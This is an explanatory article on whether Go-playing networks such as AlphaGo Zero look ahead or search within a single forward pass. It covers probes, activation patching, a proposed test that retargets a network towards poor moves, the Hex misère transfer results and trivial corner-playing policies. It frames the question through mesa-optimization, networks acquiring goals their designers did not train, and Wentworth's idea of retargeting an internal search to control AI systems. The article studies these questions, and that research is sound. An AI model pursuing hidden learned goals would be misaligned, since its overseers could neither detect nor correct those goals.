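# Do Go-playing neural networks plan internally? Retargeting tests, trivial policies and other evidence

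## What a Go network computes and what would count as planning

A Go-playing neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. It computes both in one forward pass, a single run of the position through the network's layers. Strong Go programs combine the network with an outside search, a separate program written to look ahead by trying out sequences of future moves and running the network on the positions they lead to. It is much less clear whether the network also looks ahead within a single pass, without the search, because nobody wrote its rules by hand and a training process instead adjusted millions of numbers until the outputs were good.

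Whether neural networks plan internally also matters outside Go. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a study of a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, notes that a system which pursues goals through internal reasoning may acquire goals other than those its designers trained it on. Knowing how networks plan and represent an objective could help people detect or correct such goals.

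### The game

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid, or passing. AGA (1991), the short rule set of the American Go Association, defines a liberty as a vacant point directly beside a stone, horizontally or vertically. A lone stone has up to four liberties, or up to three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and takes its stones off the board. A string with only one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move.

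An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that one player's stones enclose. The opponent gains nothing by playing into an eye unless the move takes the last liberty of the stones around it. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently alive, since the opponent would have to fill both on the same turn to capture it.

Two consecutive passes end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts her stones on the board plus the empty points that only her colour borders, and White adds komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program whose design several later Go networks follow, learned with the scoring rules that Tromp and Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. Under those rules every stone still on the board counts, even one that could not have escaped capture. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go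 without Human Knowledge* that the program could choose any legal move, even one that fills one of the player's own eyes, so the network's output covers bad moves as well as good ones.

A small corner position shows why the definition of "planning" matters. Columns are lettered and rows are numbered, so A1 is the corner point and row 1 is the edge. White has stones at C1 and E2, Black has stones at B2 and C2, and it is Black's turn. The white stone at C1 has two liberties, B1 and D1.

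If Black plays D1, the stone is in atari, and Black captures it on the second move however White replies. If White extends to B1, the resulting pair has a single liberty at A1, and Black captures both stones there. If White plays elsewhere, Black captures at B1. If Black starts at B1 instead, White saves the stone by extending to D1 and then connecting to E2 through whichever of D2 and E1 Black leaves open.

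### One position, one forward pass

AlphaGo Zero's network receives this position as a stack of 17 grids of ones and zeros, each 19 by 19. One grid marks the stones of the player to move, here B2 and C2. Another marks the opponent's stones, C1 and E2. Fourteen more show both players' stones at the seven previous time steps. This history is included because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and the current stones don't show which moves would do that. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is, which matters because only one side receives komi.

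The first layer is a convolution with 256 filters. Each filter is a small template that covers a 3-by-3 patch of the board, and the layer applies it at every point, giving 256 numbers (channels) per point. A tower of 19 residual blocks follows, or 39 in the larger version. Each block contains two more 3-by-3 convolutions and adds their result to what came in. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) writes the step for AlphaZero, the chess-playing relative of AlphaGo Zero, as

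$$z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{l-1} + g_l(z_{l-1}))$$

where $z_l$ stands for the activations (the numbers the network computes) after block $l$, $g_l$ for the two convolutions, and ReLU for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because each block adds to its input, information can persist through the tower while later blocks revise it.

This design limits a pass in two ways. Information moves only one point in each direction per convolution. The stone at E2 can affect the activations at C1 after two convolutions, but a stone on one edge of the board needs eighteen to affect the opposite edge, which takes the opening convolution and nine blocks. The number of sequential convolutions is also fixed, at 39 in the smaller tower and 79 in the larger one, however hard the position is.

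After the tower, the computation splits between a policy head and a value head. The policy head turns the final activations into 362 numbers, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, which are then converted into probabilities. The value head turns the same activations into a single number $v$ between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move should win. The heads work in parallel, so $v$ is never used to calculate the move probabilities. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) still uses this basic design, keeping the AlphaGo Zero tower without its normalisation layers and attaching 362 outputs that estimate the worth of each move.

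### How the outside search trains the network

During play and training, AlphaGo Zero runs Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply taking the policy head's most probable move. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the tree stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy head, the number of times $N(s,a)$ the search has tried the move, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions the move led to.

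One round of the search, called a simulation, begins at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The term $U$ favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so in the long run the average value $Q$ decides. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search runs one forward pass on it. The policy head supplies priors for the new position's moves, and the value head supplies $v$, which the search carries back up the path, raising each visit count by one and updating each average. After 1,600 such simulations, about 0.4 seconds of work, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

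Those counts are also the lesson for the network. Silver and colleagues convert them into search probabilities $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, with $\tau$ a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution, and adjust the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 or −1 depending on who won the game, $p_a$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the search's. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the open-source program KataGo, stresses that the target is this full distribution, not just the move the program played.

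Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early network gives B1 a probability of 0.5 in the corner position and D1 only 0.3. The search tries B1 first, reaches positions where White has connected, and evaluates them as poor. It then tries D1 and reaches the capture. Of 1,600 visits, D1 ends with 1,200 and B1 with 100, so at $\tau = 1$ the targets are 0.75 for D1 and 0.0625 for B1. For a policy head of this kind, the gradient of the loss with respect to each move's raw score is $p_a - \pi_a$, so training pushes D1's score up in proportion to 0.45 and B1's down in proportion to 0.4375.

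The search found D1 by trying moves, but training corrects the network using only the difference between two lists of probabilities, which doesn't include White's extension to B1 or Black's capture at A1. Any change to the weights that removes this difference works equally well, whether the network stores a rule about the shape of the stones or works out the capture. Reproducing the results of a search therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned to search.

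### Heuristic, look-ahead and internal search

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the current position to a move or an evaluation without representing future moves. In the corner position, the rule might be to play on the open side of an enemy edge stone when my stones are above it and diagonally above it on the corner side. The stones are within a few points of one another, so the first few convolutions can detect the whole arrangement. A network using this rule outputs D1, but its activations don't represent White's reply or the capture.

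Look-ahead means representing future moves along at least one line of play and using them to choose the present move. A network with look-ahead, unlike one using the heuristic, would contain activations that represent the continuation (White B1, Black A1), and these would contribute to D1's high probability. Erasing only the representation of the capture at A1 should therefore lower the probability of D1.

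Internal search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Under their definition, the evaluation can use rough rules instead of an exact model of each future position. In the corner, a network that searches would represent both the line that begins with D1 and ends in a capture and the line that begins with B1 and ends with White's stones connected. It would assign each line a value and choose by comparing them. Raising the value of the B1 line inside the network should then shift probability from D1 to B1.

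Planning covers both look-ahead and internal search. All three networks play D1, so we can't tell them apart by their move. The border between heuristic and look-ahead is also less sharp than the example suggests, because a stored pattern may span several moves. This difficulty has led to a dispute over chess networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues give a stricter, testable definition of planning. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say a network causally represents a plan if some simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, meets two conditions. First, $m$ can use the network's current internal state, $z_t$, and a possible later state of the puzzle, $s_k$, to predict the action $a_k$ that the network will take there, with sufficient accuracy on average. Second, changing $z_t$ changes the later actions in the way that $m$ predicts.

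Their definition needs some adjustment for Go. Sokoban has no opponent, but in Go a planned Black move at A1 may make sense only if White has played B1, so a plan must include a guess at the opponent's replies or branch on them. The Sokoban network also carries its internal state from one move to the next, while an AlphaGo Zero-style network discards its activations after each pass and starts again from the board. Rewriting a represented future move can therefore change only the move the network is choosing now. For Go, the causal condition becomes that the represented future must influence the present choice, as the definition of look-ahead requires.

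A goal slot is a separate, replaceable representation of the objective inside a network. The outside search has something close to one, because it takes its estimate of success from $v$. If the sign of $v$ were reversed, the same search would look for ways to lose. The value head cannot serve as a goal slot within a single pass, because the policy head does not use $v$. Reversing $v$ would therefore leave the move probabilities unchanged. If the network has a goal slot, it must be in the tower, but a network made of heuristics need not have one. A proposed test, which retargets a Go network towards poor moves, is based on the possibility of such a slot.

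### Does the outside search remove the incentive?

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search might make it less useful for a network to learn a search of its own, because the program already does explicitly what the network would otherwise have to do implicitly. They call a learned model that itself carries out optimisation, for instance by searching over actions, a mesa-optimizer. They also expect limits on computing time to favour ready-made heuristics over search during play. A network's fixed number of layers is such a limit.

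The same essay also gives reasons why a Go network might search internally. Simple rules suffice for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but Go has far too many positions for a network to store an answer to each. A general search procedure can compactly replace a great many specific answers, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues say only that outside search "might decrease the benefit" of internal search, which leaves open that some benefit remains.

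The loss function scores the policy head's raw probabilities, before the search improves them. A poor guess at D1 adds the same loss whether or not the search later finds the move. Silver and colleagues report that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the raw probabilities do, so the network still has room to improve. A better guess also makes the next round of searches stronger, which gives the network a stronger target to match. Training therefore keeps rewarding better one-pass guesses, and look-ahead inside the pass is one way to produce them.

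But training rewards accuracy, and heuristics also improve accuracy. Internal search has to compete with them for the same channels and layers, and it has far less computation available than the outside search. The outside search runs a complete forward pass for each new position, so 1,600 simulations take roughly 1,600 passes. A single pass cannot repeat that procedure step by step. At most, it could perform a much smaller search, such as working out one short line or a few candidate lines in parallel in different channels.

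Readers of the essay argued over how far heuristics can go. One commenter expected a large enough bundle of learned heuristics to reach any level of play on realistic tasks. Another suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already performs some search, and would have to perform more to match the full program. The thread also included an extreme case, a game in which two players take turns adding an "A" or a "B" to a string. After each turn, a scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the string with its hash, and the first bit after ten turns decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern for a heuristic to use, so a player seemingly has to work through the possible continuations. Go falls somewhere between this game and tic-tac-toe, because it has many patterns but also many positions where a single stone overturns them. None of the commenters offered measurements, and researchers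 have to examine a trained network's activations to find out what it does, because reasoning about incentives cannot establish that.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small, usually linear model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To look for the continuation in the corner position, they could collect many positions with a capture of this kind, record the activations after some block, and train a probe to predict where Black's second move will fall. Success would show that the activations contain enough information to predict the move, but not that the network uses that information. Taufeeque and colleagues say explicitly that showing use also requires changing the activations so that the probe's reading changes, and checking that the behaviour follows. In KataGo, for example, Wu added an output that learns to predict the opponent's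 next reply, purely to speed up training, and the program does not use the prediction afterwards. A probe could well find White's likely reply in such a network whether or not the reply plays any part in the choice of move.

Activation patching tests for use directly. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. A suitable partner for the corner position is the same board with a white stone added at D2. A black stone at D1 then has a single liberty, at E1. White captures it there, and the stone at C1 is safe. If $L$ is the log probability of D1, the effect of a patch is

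$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{partner}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the copied activations account for the whole difference between the two boards. A large effect locates information that the choice of D1 depends on, but does not identify it. The copied numbers might encode a future move, White's capture at E1, or merely the added stone at D2, which a heuristic could use as well. To tell these apart, researchers have to patch activations that stand for the future move while leaving those for the present stones untouched.

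## Retargeting a Go network to choose poor moves

Researchers use probes and activation patching to look for future moves inside a network that is playing normally. In the proposed retargeting test, they would instead take a network trained to win, alter a small part of it so that it chooses poor moves, and measure how much data, training or alteration this takes. If it takes very little, the network may contain a search that can serve one aim as well as another. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for a Go network. In the nearest published work, researchers retrained networks that play Hex, another board game, after reversing the rule for who wins.

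### The procedure

A Go player can do badly in several ways, so the researchers first have to define a poor move. Let $V(s,a)$ be the outside search's estimate of the result after move $a$ in position $s$, from the side of the player who makes the move and on the assumption that both players then try to win. The poorest move is the one with the lowest $V$. The researchers run the search on a set of positions, record the poorest move in each as the new training target, and keep other positions back for testing. On a test position where the altered network chooses $\hat a$, its score is

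$$r(s) = \frac{\max_a V(s,a) - V(s,\hat a)}{\max_a V(s,a) - \min_a V(s,a)}$$

so that 0 means the best move on the board and 1 the worst. Positions where all moves are about equally good have to be left out, because the denominator is close to zero.

In the corner position, suppose that capturing the white stone with D1 has a value of 0.6, letting it escape with B1 has a value of 0.2, and the worst move on the board has a value of −0.4. The original network plays D1 and scores 0. An altered network that plays B1 scores 0.4. B1 is a mistake, but it is much better than the worst move.

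Losing the whole game is a different target from choosing poor moves. It is easy against an opponent who is trying to win and much harder against one who is also trying to lose, as in the misère version of a game. To choose the move with the lowest $V$, the network can use what it has already learned about how strong players punish mistakes, whereas misère play requires knowledge of a game it has never played.

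The researchers would then plot the average score against the number of training positions to find how many positions the network needs to reach an agreed score, such as 0.9. Choosing poor moves may be easy for any network, so they would also train a fresh network of the same design on the same targets for comparison. If the fresh network needs 500,000 positions and the retargeted one needs 500, the earlier training has reduced the number of positions needed by a factor of 1,000. Choosing legal moves at random gives a second baseline, since most legal moves in a typical position are much worse than the best one.

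### Three places to make the change

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on the new targets. To keep the change small, researchers can freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to them. In the smaller AlphaGo Zero tower, each convolution after the first has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, which form a matrix of 256 rows and 2,304 columns. Multiplying a column of 256 numbers by a row of 2,304 gives a correction of the same shape with only 2,560 trainable numbers. The 38 convolutions in the residual blocks then have 97,280 trainable numbers in total, about 0.4% of their original weights. That is still enough to hold many new rules. Fine-tuning might redirect an existing search or teach the network a new habit, and the score looks the same in both cases.

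Another option is to freeze the whole tower and train a new output head in place of the policy head. AlphaGo Zero's policy head reduces the 256 channels at each point to two, then maps the resulting 722 numbers to 362 move scores. It has roughly 262,000 weights, a little over 1% of the network. This version has a serious weakness as a test of planning, because it could make the planner look like the rigid network. If the tower compares several lines and passes on only the winner, the new head receives a strong signal for D1 and no information about which move would be worst. It can learn to avoid D1, but it cannot make the tower search for the worst move instead, because the search finishes before the head runs. A tower that relies on heuristics might do better, provided its final activations still describe the weak groups and shared liberties from which a head can work out bad moves.

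Editing activations requires no new training of the network, only a good idea of where to intervene. Suppose researchers find a direction $d$, a list of 256 numbers scaled to length one, along which the activations after block $l$ record how well an imagined line turns out. They could reverse that record at every point of the board with

$$z_l' = z_l - 2\,(d^\top z_l)\,d$$

and leave everything else alone. Later layers that pick the line with the highest recorded outcome would now pick the worst one.

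The right $d$ is hard to find. A direction that separates won positions from lost ones is easy to compute, but it may represent the current state of the game instead of the value of a simulated outcome. Reversing it would then make the later layers treat a won position as lost and favour moves that suit a losing player, such as risky invasions, which are still attempts to win. Researchers can check for this in positions where the desperate move differs from the worst move.

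### The argument from retargeting to planning

The idea of redirecting a search inside a trained network comes from Wentworth's (2022) post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, which proposes it as a way to control AI systems. Given good enough tools for reading a network, people would find its internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find its search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the possibility that a system pursues an objective other than the one its designers trained it on, but people would still have to choose a good target.

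Wentworth's proposal assumes that the network has learned concepts close enough to human ones to serve as targets, and that it contains a search that people can retarget. The first assumption is fairly safe in Go, since "losing" is a simple target and the network already estimates who will win. The second is in dispute, so the Go test doesn't assume it. Researchers try to retarget the network and, if they succeed, infer that it contains a search.

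1. A network that plans keeps its goal apart from the machinery that explores moves.
2. Researchers can therefore swap the goal cheaply.
3. Researchers cannot cheaply redirect a network made of heuristics that serve only winning.

If all three hold, easy redirection is evidence of planning. Wentworth's proposal depends on something like the first two, but not the third, because someone who only wants to control a system has no reason to care whether a system without search would have been just as easy to redirect.

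### Outcome devaluation in rats

Animal psychologists make a similar inference. A rat may press a lever for food because it expects and wants the food, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. To find out which, experimenters make the food undesirable and see whether the rat's pressing changes at once.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version in 1981, *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then paired one kind with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so the rats learned to avoid it. For some rats this was the earned pellet, and for others it was the free one. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it now produced nothing. The rats that had learned to avoid the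 earned pellet pressed less than the others.

Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. New learning about the lever cannot explain it either, because no pellets arrived during the test and the rats had never pressed the lever for a pellet they disliked. The change in the food's value must have affected their pressing through some stored link between pressing and the food. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

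Fine-tuning a Go network on poor moves lacks that safeguard because it rewards the new behaviour directly, as if the experimenters had punished the rats for pressing. A test closer to the rat experiment would train the change on one kind of position, such as openings, and test it on another, such as captures in the corner. An activation edit computed without any examples of poor moves would be closer still. Random edits of the same size could serve as a control, like the free pellet, and show whether any disturbance makes the network play badly.

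In a 1982 follow-up, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. This suggests that long practice can shift control from goals to habit. The two groups looked alike before the devaluation, so skilled performance alone isn't enough to tell which process produces it. A Go network trains on the same objective for millions of positions, which makes it a likely place to find habits if networks form them in a comparable way. But rats and convolutional networks differ too much for the experiment to count as evidence about Go.

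### Whether a planner's goal is separable

A network could count as planning without storing its goal in a separate part. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper adds that a single network could do this with outcomes, predictions and plans represented only implicitly in its weights and activations. An implicit preference for winning could be spread over thousands of weights, leaving no single part to replace.

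AlphaGo Zero's complete program is a useful test case because it certainly searches. If someone reverses the sign of $v$ so that the program aims to lose, the policy head still proposes moves for winning. While the average values of the moves are equal, the search formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and a poor move with a prior of 0.0001 would get none of 1,600 simulations. The search tries such moves only after the reversed values have lowered the averages of the strong ones, and this has to happen again in every later position it explores. So even a program with an obvious place to change the goal loses some efficiency when someone changes only the goal.

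A commenter on Wentworth's post made this objection with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Stockfish combines search, which is retargetable, with specialised heuristics that help only with winning. If someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would be useless for speeding up the search, and its endgame tables would need recomputing. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. (Each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so taken literally the goal is met before the first move. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end would make a better example.)

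Stockfish skips lines that cannot affect its choice, and it skips far more of them when it examines the best moves first. With 35 legal moves per turn and a search six moves deep, counting both players' moves, perfect ordering leaves about 86,000 final positions to examine, while the worst ordering leaves $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion. If an engine orders moves in a way that suits winning, giving it a new goal could therefore make it search much less deeply in the same computing time. Someone who judged it only by its play after the change might conclude that it had never searched.

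This objection is weaker for poor moves than for pawns, though, if "poor" means the lowest $V$. An operator can leave Stockfish as it is, have it evaluate the position after each legal move, and play the move with the lowest result instead of the highest. The opponent still plays to win, so every heuristic for finding the opponent's best reply remains useful. The objection applies fully to misère play, because both players' aims have changed and a good evaluation of the ordinary game may be badly wrong for the new one.

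Wentworth had a reply to the general worry about heuristics, in an exchange with another commenter. The exchange used A* search, a method that looks for a short path by always extending the route with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to point $n$ and $h(n)$ an estimate of the distance left. The commenter argued that anyone retargeting such a search must change the estimate $h$ as well as the goal, and that good estimates are very specific to both setting and goal. Wentworth answered that a search can generate estimates by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any destination. Such a heuristic depends on the environment and not on the goal.

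Some Go heuristics hold whatever a player wants, such as "a string with one liberty can be captured next turn." Others, such as "this shape is worth playing," depend on the player's goal, at least if a network learned them from games that both sides tried to win. How much of a Go network's knowledge is of the first kind is an open question, and the answer largely determines how easily a search inside the network could switch to a different goal.

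The commenter also distinguished a system that contains a search routine and calls it on many different problems from a system that is itself a search, run once per input with the same objective every time. Training could fill the second kind with shortcuts specific to that objective. Wentworth pictured the first kind, in which a search that keeps breaking problems into subproblems needs a way to accept new goals. AlphaGo Zero's network looks like the second kind from outside, since none of its 17 input grids can change the aim from winning to losing. But a game of Go also contains local problems, such as capturing a string, connecting two groups or making a second eye. A network could have a general routine for those, with the string to capture as a replaceable input, and still have no way to change the aim of the whole game. Researchers could look for such a routine by trying to switch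 the local goal, for example from capturing the stone at C1 to letting it live.

Work on chess gives a reason to doubt that planning and a goal slot go together. Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, looks ahead within a single pass. But Jenner writes in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post about the work, that he thinks it "quite unlikely" that the network contains retargetable search. He expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and says it could work without representing the objective of winning anywhere. The team did not look for a goal slot, so this is an informed opinion, not a finding. If Jenner is right, Leela would fail a retargeting test even though it looks ahead.

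Jenner also describes a kind of look-ahead that is hard to retarget for a different reason. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line ends badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by a heuristic. If researchers reversed the evaluation of how the line ends, the network would reject good lines and fall back on a safe move, when the researchers wanted a poor one. Heuristics for winning would still choose which line to follow. Such a network represents future moves and uses them, but it has no mechanism for finding the worst move on the board.

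Some evidence points to a partial separation between a network's look-ahead and its preferences. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that Leela's intermediate layers solve but its final output gets wrong. According to the paper, look-ahead works normally in these positions, but learned preferences for safety override the solution. Steering the network against its safety concepts recovered the correct move in most of the puzzles, so researchers can weaken one of the network's preferences while its look-ahead stays useful. However, the steering led to better moves, which ordinary training already favours. Retargeting the same network to lose would have to overcome much more of what it learned.

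### Whether heuristics resist redirection

The premise that heuristics are expensive to redirect is the weakest of the three. Let $x_a$ be the policy head's raw score for move $a$, before the scores become probabilities. Reversing every score gives new probabilities

$$p'_a = \frac{e^{-x_a}}{\sum_b e^{-x_b}}$$

and the move that was least likely becomes the most likely. This costs a single sign, and it works on a network of pure heuristics just as it does on one that searches.

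The reversed network might not find the worst move. Training changes a move's raw score only to the extent that $p_a$ differs from the search's $\pi_a$. A mildly bad move and a disastrous one may each have $p_a = 0.0001$ and $\pi_a = 0$, so training hardly changes either score and does little to rank one below the other. The order of the lowest scores probably carries some information, but training has shaped it less than any other part of the output. A demanding threshold for $r(s)$ therefore matters, because reversing the sign might be enough on its own to reach a score of 0.6.

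Heuristics for different goals can also share most of their parts. A network needs to detect strings in atari both to save them and to throw them away. Rules for and against filling one's own eyes use the same eye detector and may differ only in the sign of one weight. In that case, easy retargeting shows only that the network has learned useful features of Go, which is not in dispute. Some ways of playing badly, such as always playing in a corner, hardly need even those features.

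Programmers of weak Go opponents already use the output in this way. A forum poster in *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain* says that most of the weaker opponents in KaTrain, a program for practising against KataGo, just use the policy network's probabilities for all the moves. The poster also warns that one scheme for checking these opponents' moves could produce a bot that is nominally a weak amateur but suddenly plays like a top professional when its opponent invades. A bot that is weak on average can therefore keep its original skill and still use it to try to win, so a retargeting test needs scores for individual positions as well as game results.

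### Hex networks retrained to lose

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect her own two opposite sides. In Misère Hex, a player who completes her connection loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved networks between the two games as part of a large study of whether training on one game saves time on another. They did not test for planning.

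Each network had 222,464 trainable parameters, about a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's, and learned by self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers trained networks on ordinary Hex, on boards of five sizes, and another on Misère Hex, on an 11 by 11 board, for 20 hours each. They then played each Hex network against the misère network at Misère Hex, with 800 search iterations per move on both sides. They did this first without further training, then after 20 more hours of training on Misère Hex. In a separate run, they reset the final layers before the policy and value heads to random values and trained for the same 20 hours.

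| Board of the original Hex network | Wins with no further training | Wins after 20 more hours | Wins after 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 56.67% | 87.33% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 93.67% | 96.33% |
| 11 × 11 | 0% | 98.33% | 93.00% |
| 13 × 13 | 0% | 57.33% | 73.33% |
| 19 × 19 | 0% | 3.33% | 0.67% |

The zeros are expected if the networks were still aiming to connect. The 98.33% suggests that much of what the 11 by 11 network learned about winning the original game also helped it in the misère version. Its opponent had only half as much training in total, but the extra hours alone probably don't explain the result, because a network that spent its first 20 hours on 11 by 11 Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, won only 23% after the same 20 hours of misère training.

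The results from the 19 by 19 board show that earlier training can also hinder retraining. Networks on large boards complete fewer rounds of training in 20 hours, because each pass and each game takes longer, and the 19 by 19 network was still losing almost every game after its retraining. Earlier training also did not help equally in both directions. After 20 hours of retraining on ordinary Hex, the misère network won 45.33% of its games against the 11 by 11 Hex network, so its earlier training had given it no advantage. If the goal could be swapped freely, the benefit should be more even, although the misère network may simply have learned less in its first 20 hours.

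None of these results show that a Go network can be redirected by briefly retraining a small part of it. Soemers and colleagues allowed every layer to change and retrained for as long as the original training. They compared only the finished networks, so we can't tell whether the 11 by 11 network adapted in ten minutes or nineteen hours. They also used the outside search in every game, so we can't tell what the network could do in one pass. A network that relied on heuristics about connected stones could have gained the same advantage as one that searched internally. To test for planning in Go, researchers would need to limit the number of weights that can change, record the score throughout the retraining, and take each move from a single forward pass.

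### What a failed test would show

The premises are matters of probability, so the value of a result depends on how often each kind of network would produce it. The odds that a network plans should change by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{planning})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{heuristics only})}$$

As an invented example, suppose a lenient test accepts any clearly bad move, and researchers can redirect 60% of planning networks and 50% of heuristic ones with little effort. Either result would then be weak evidence, since a success would multiply the odds that a network plans by 1.2 and a failure would multiply them by 0.8.

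Suppose a strict test requires the worst move in unfamiliar kinds of position and excludes simple shortcuts. Suppose also that only 30% of planners pass, since many have no goal slot, but only 2% of heuristic networks do. Someone who starts at even odds that a network plans would move to about 94% if it passes, which multiplies the odds by 15, and to about 42% if it fails, which multiplies them by 0.71. Passing a well-designed test can thus be strong evidence for planning, while failing it is only weak evidence against. This gap widens the more seriously one takes the Stockfish objection and Jenner's doubt about Leela.

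Retargeting could fail for several reasons even if the network plans. The network's preference for winning may be spread through its heuristics, or its search may consider only moves that those heuristics propose. The researchers may have edited the wrong layer. Wentworth expected that some targets would be hard to express in a network's internal terms, and "the worst move" could be one of them for a network that has learned to discard bad moves early. A failure is still evidence that the network has no goal that people can reach and replace with the method they tried, which would make it harder to control by retargeting whether or not it plans.

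Researchers could learn more from a failure to retarget a Go network if they first tested their method on a network with a known switch. They might add an eighteenth input grid to the AlphaGo Zero design, filled with ones when the task is to win and zeros when it is to lose, and train the network on both tasks. They would then hold that grid at ones and try to produce losing play by editing only the activations. If they find the switch this way but find nothing like it in an ordinary Go network, they have some reason to think the ordinary network has no goal slot. They would still need probes and patching to find out whether it looks ahead without one.

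## How trivial policies pass the test, and how to rule them out

A successful retargeting test is weak evidence of planning if the target is easy, and "play badly" is a very easy target. A rule that barely uses the board position can meet it, so the premise that heuristics are hard to redirect fails.

### A policy that always plays in a corner

A trivial policy meets a target while using little or no information about the position. One example is the corner policy, which plays the first legal point on a fixed list of all 361 points. The list starts with the corners A1, T1, A19 and T19 (Go boards skip the letter I), continues with the points beside them and works inwards. The policy has to check which points are free, but it ignores who owns the stones, which groups are weak and what the opponent threatens.

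How bad its moves are depends on the stage of the game. On an empty board, moving first is worth about 7 points, roughly the amount komi gives White to compensate. A stone at A1 does almost nothing, so playing there effectively gives White the first move and takes Black from 7 points ahead to 7 behind. No other opening move is much worse, because Black has no stones or territory to lose yet.

Suppose that, late in the game, White surrounds a black group of 30 stones with two one-point eyes, and the most valuable move left is worth 2 points. If Black plays in a corner that White already controls, she loses those 2 points. If she fills one of the group's eyes, White plays in the other and captures the whole group. Black loses the group's 32 points of stones and eyes and White gains them, so the margin changes by 64. These point losses are illustrative. With $V$ measured in points, the score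 $r(s)$ for the corner move is as follows:

| Position | Points lost in the corner | Points lost by the worst move | $r(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Late position with a large two-eyed group | 2 | 64 | 0.03 |

The average therefore depends on the test set. If 90% of the positions resemble the empty board and 10% resemble the late one, the corner policy averages 0.90, which a careful researcher might have set as the threshold for success. If the shares are equal, it averages 0.52.

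A network can adopt this policy with a tiny change. The last step of AlphaGo Zero's policy head adds a constant to each move's score. Researchers could produce the whole list by making 361 of those constants very large, in descending order, without changing the more than 22 million weights of the tower. Fine-tuning would also produce something similar early on. If the target lies on A1 in 40% of the training positions, the gradient $p_a - \pi_a$ raises A1's constant until the average probability of A1 is about 0.4. The network can do this without using any feature of the position. After that, further progress depends on telling one position from another.

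### Poor moves, worst moves and lost games

If researchers ask only for a poor move, such as one that loses at least 5 points, the corner policy meets that target through most of the opening, and random legal moves would too.

The worst move is a harder target because, in the late position, the network has to find a large group that depends on two eyes and then fill one of them. It can still do this with a heuristic such as "fill an eye of my largest two-eyed group," without representing any future moves. Positions in which the worst move loses a fight ten moves later would be more demanding, because it may not be clear from the stones which group will die.

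Under area scoring, Black can pass on every turn and lose even to an opponent who is also trying to lose. Black never has a stone on the board, so her score is always zero, while White scores whatever area she occupies plus 7.5 points of komi. Researchers who want to use this target have to forbid passing, at least until the board is nearly full.

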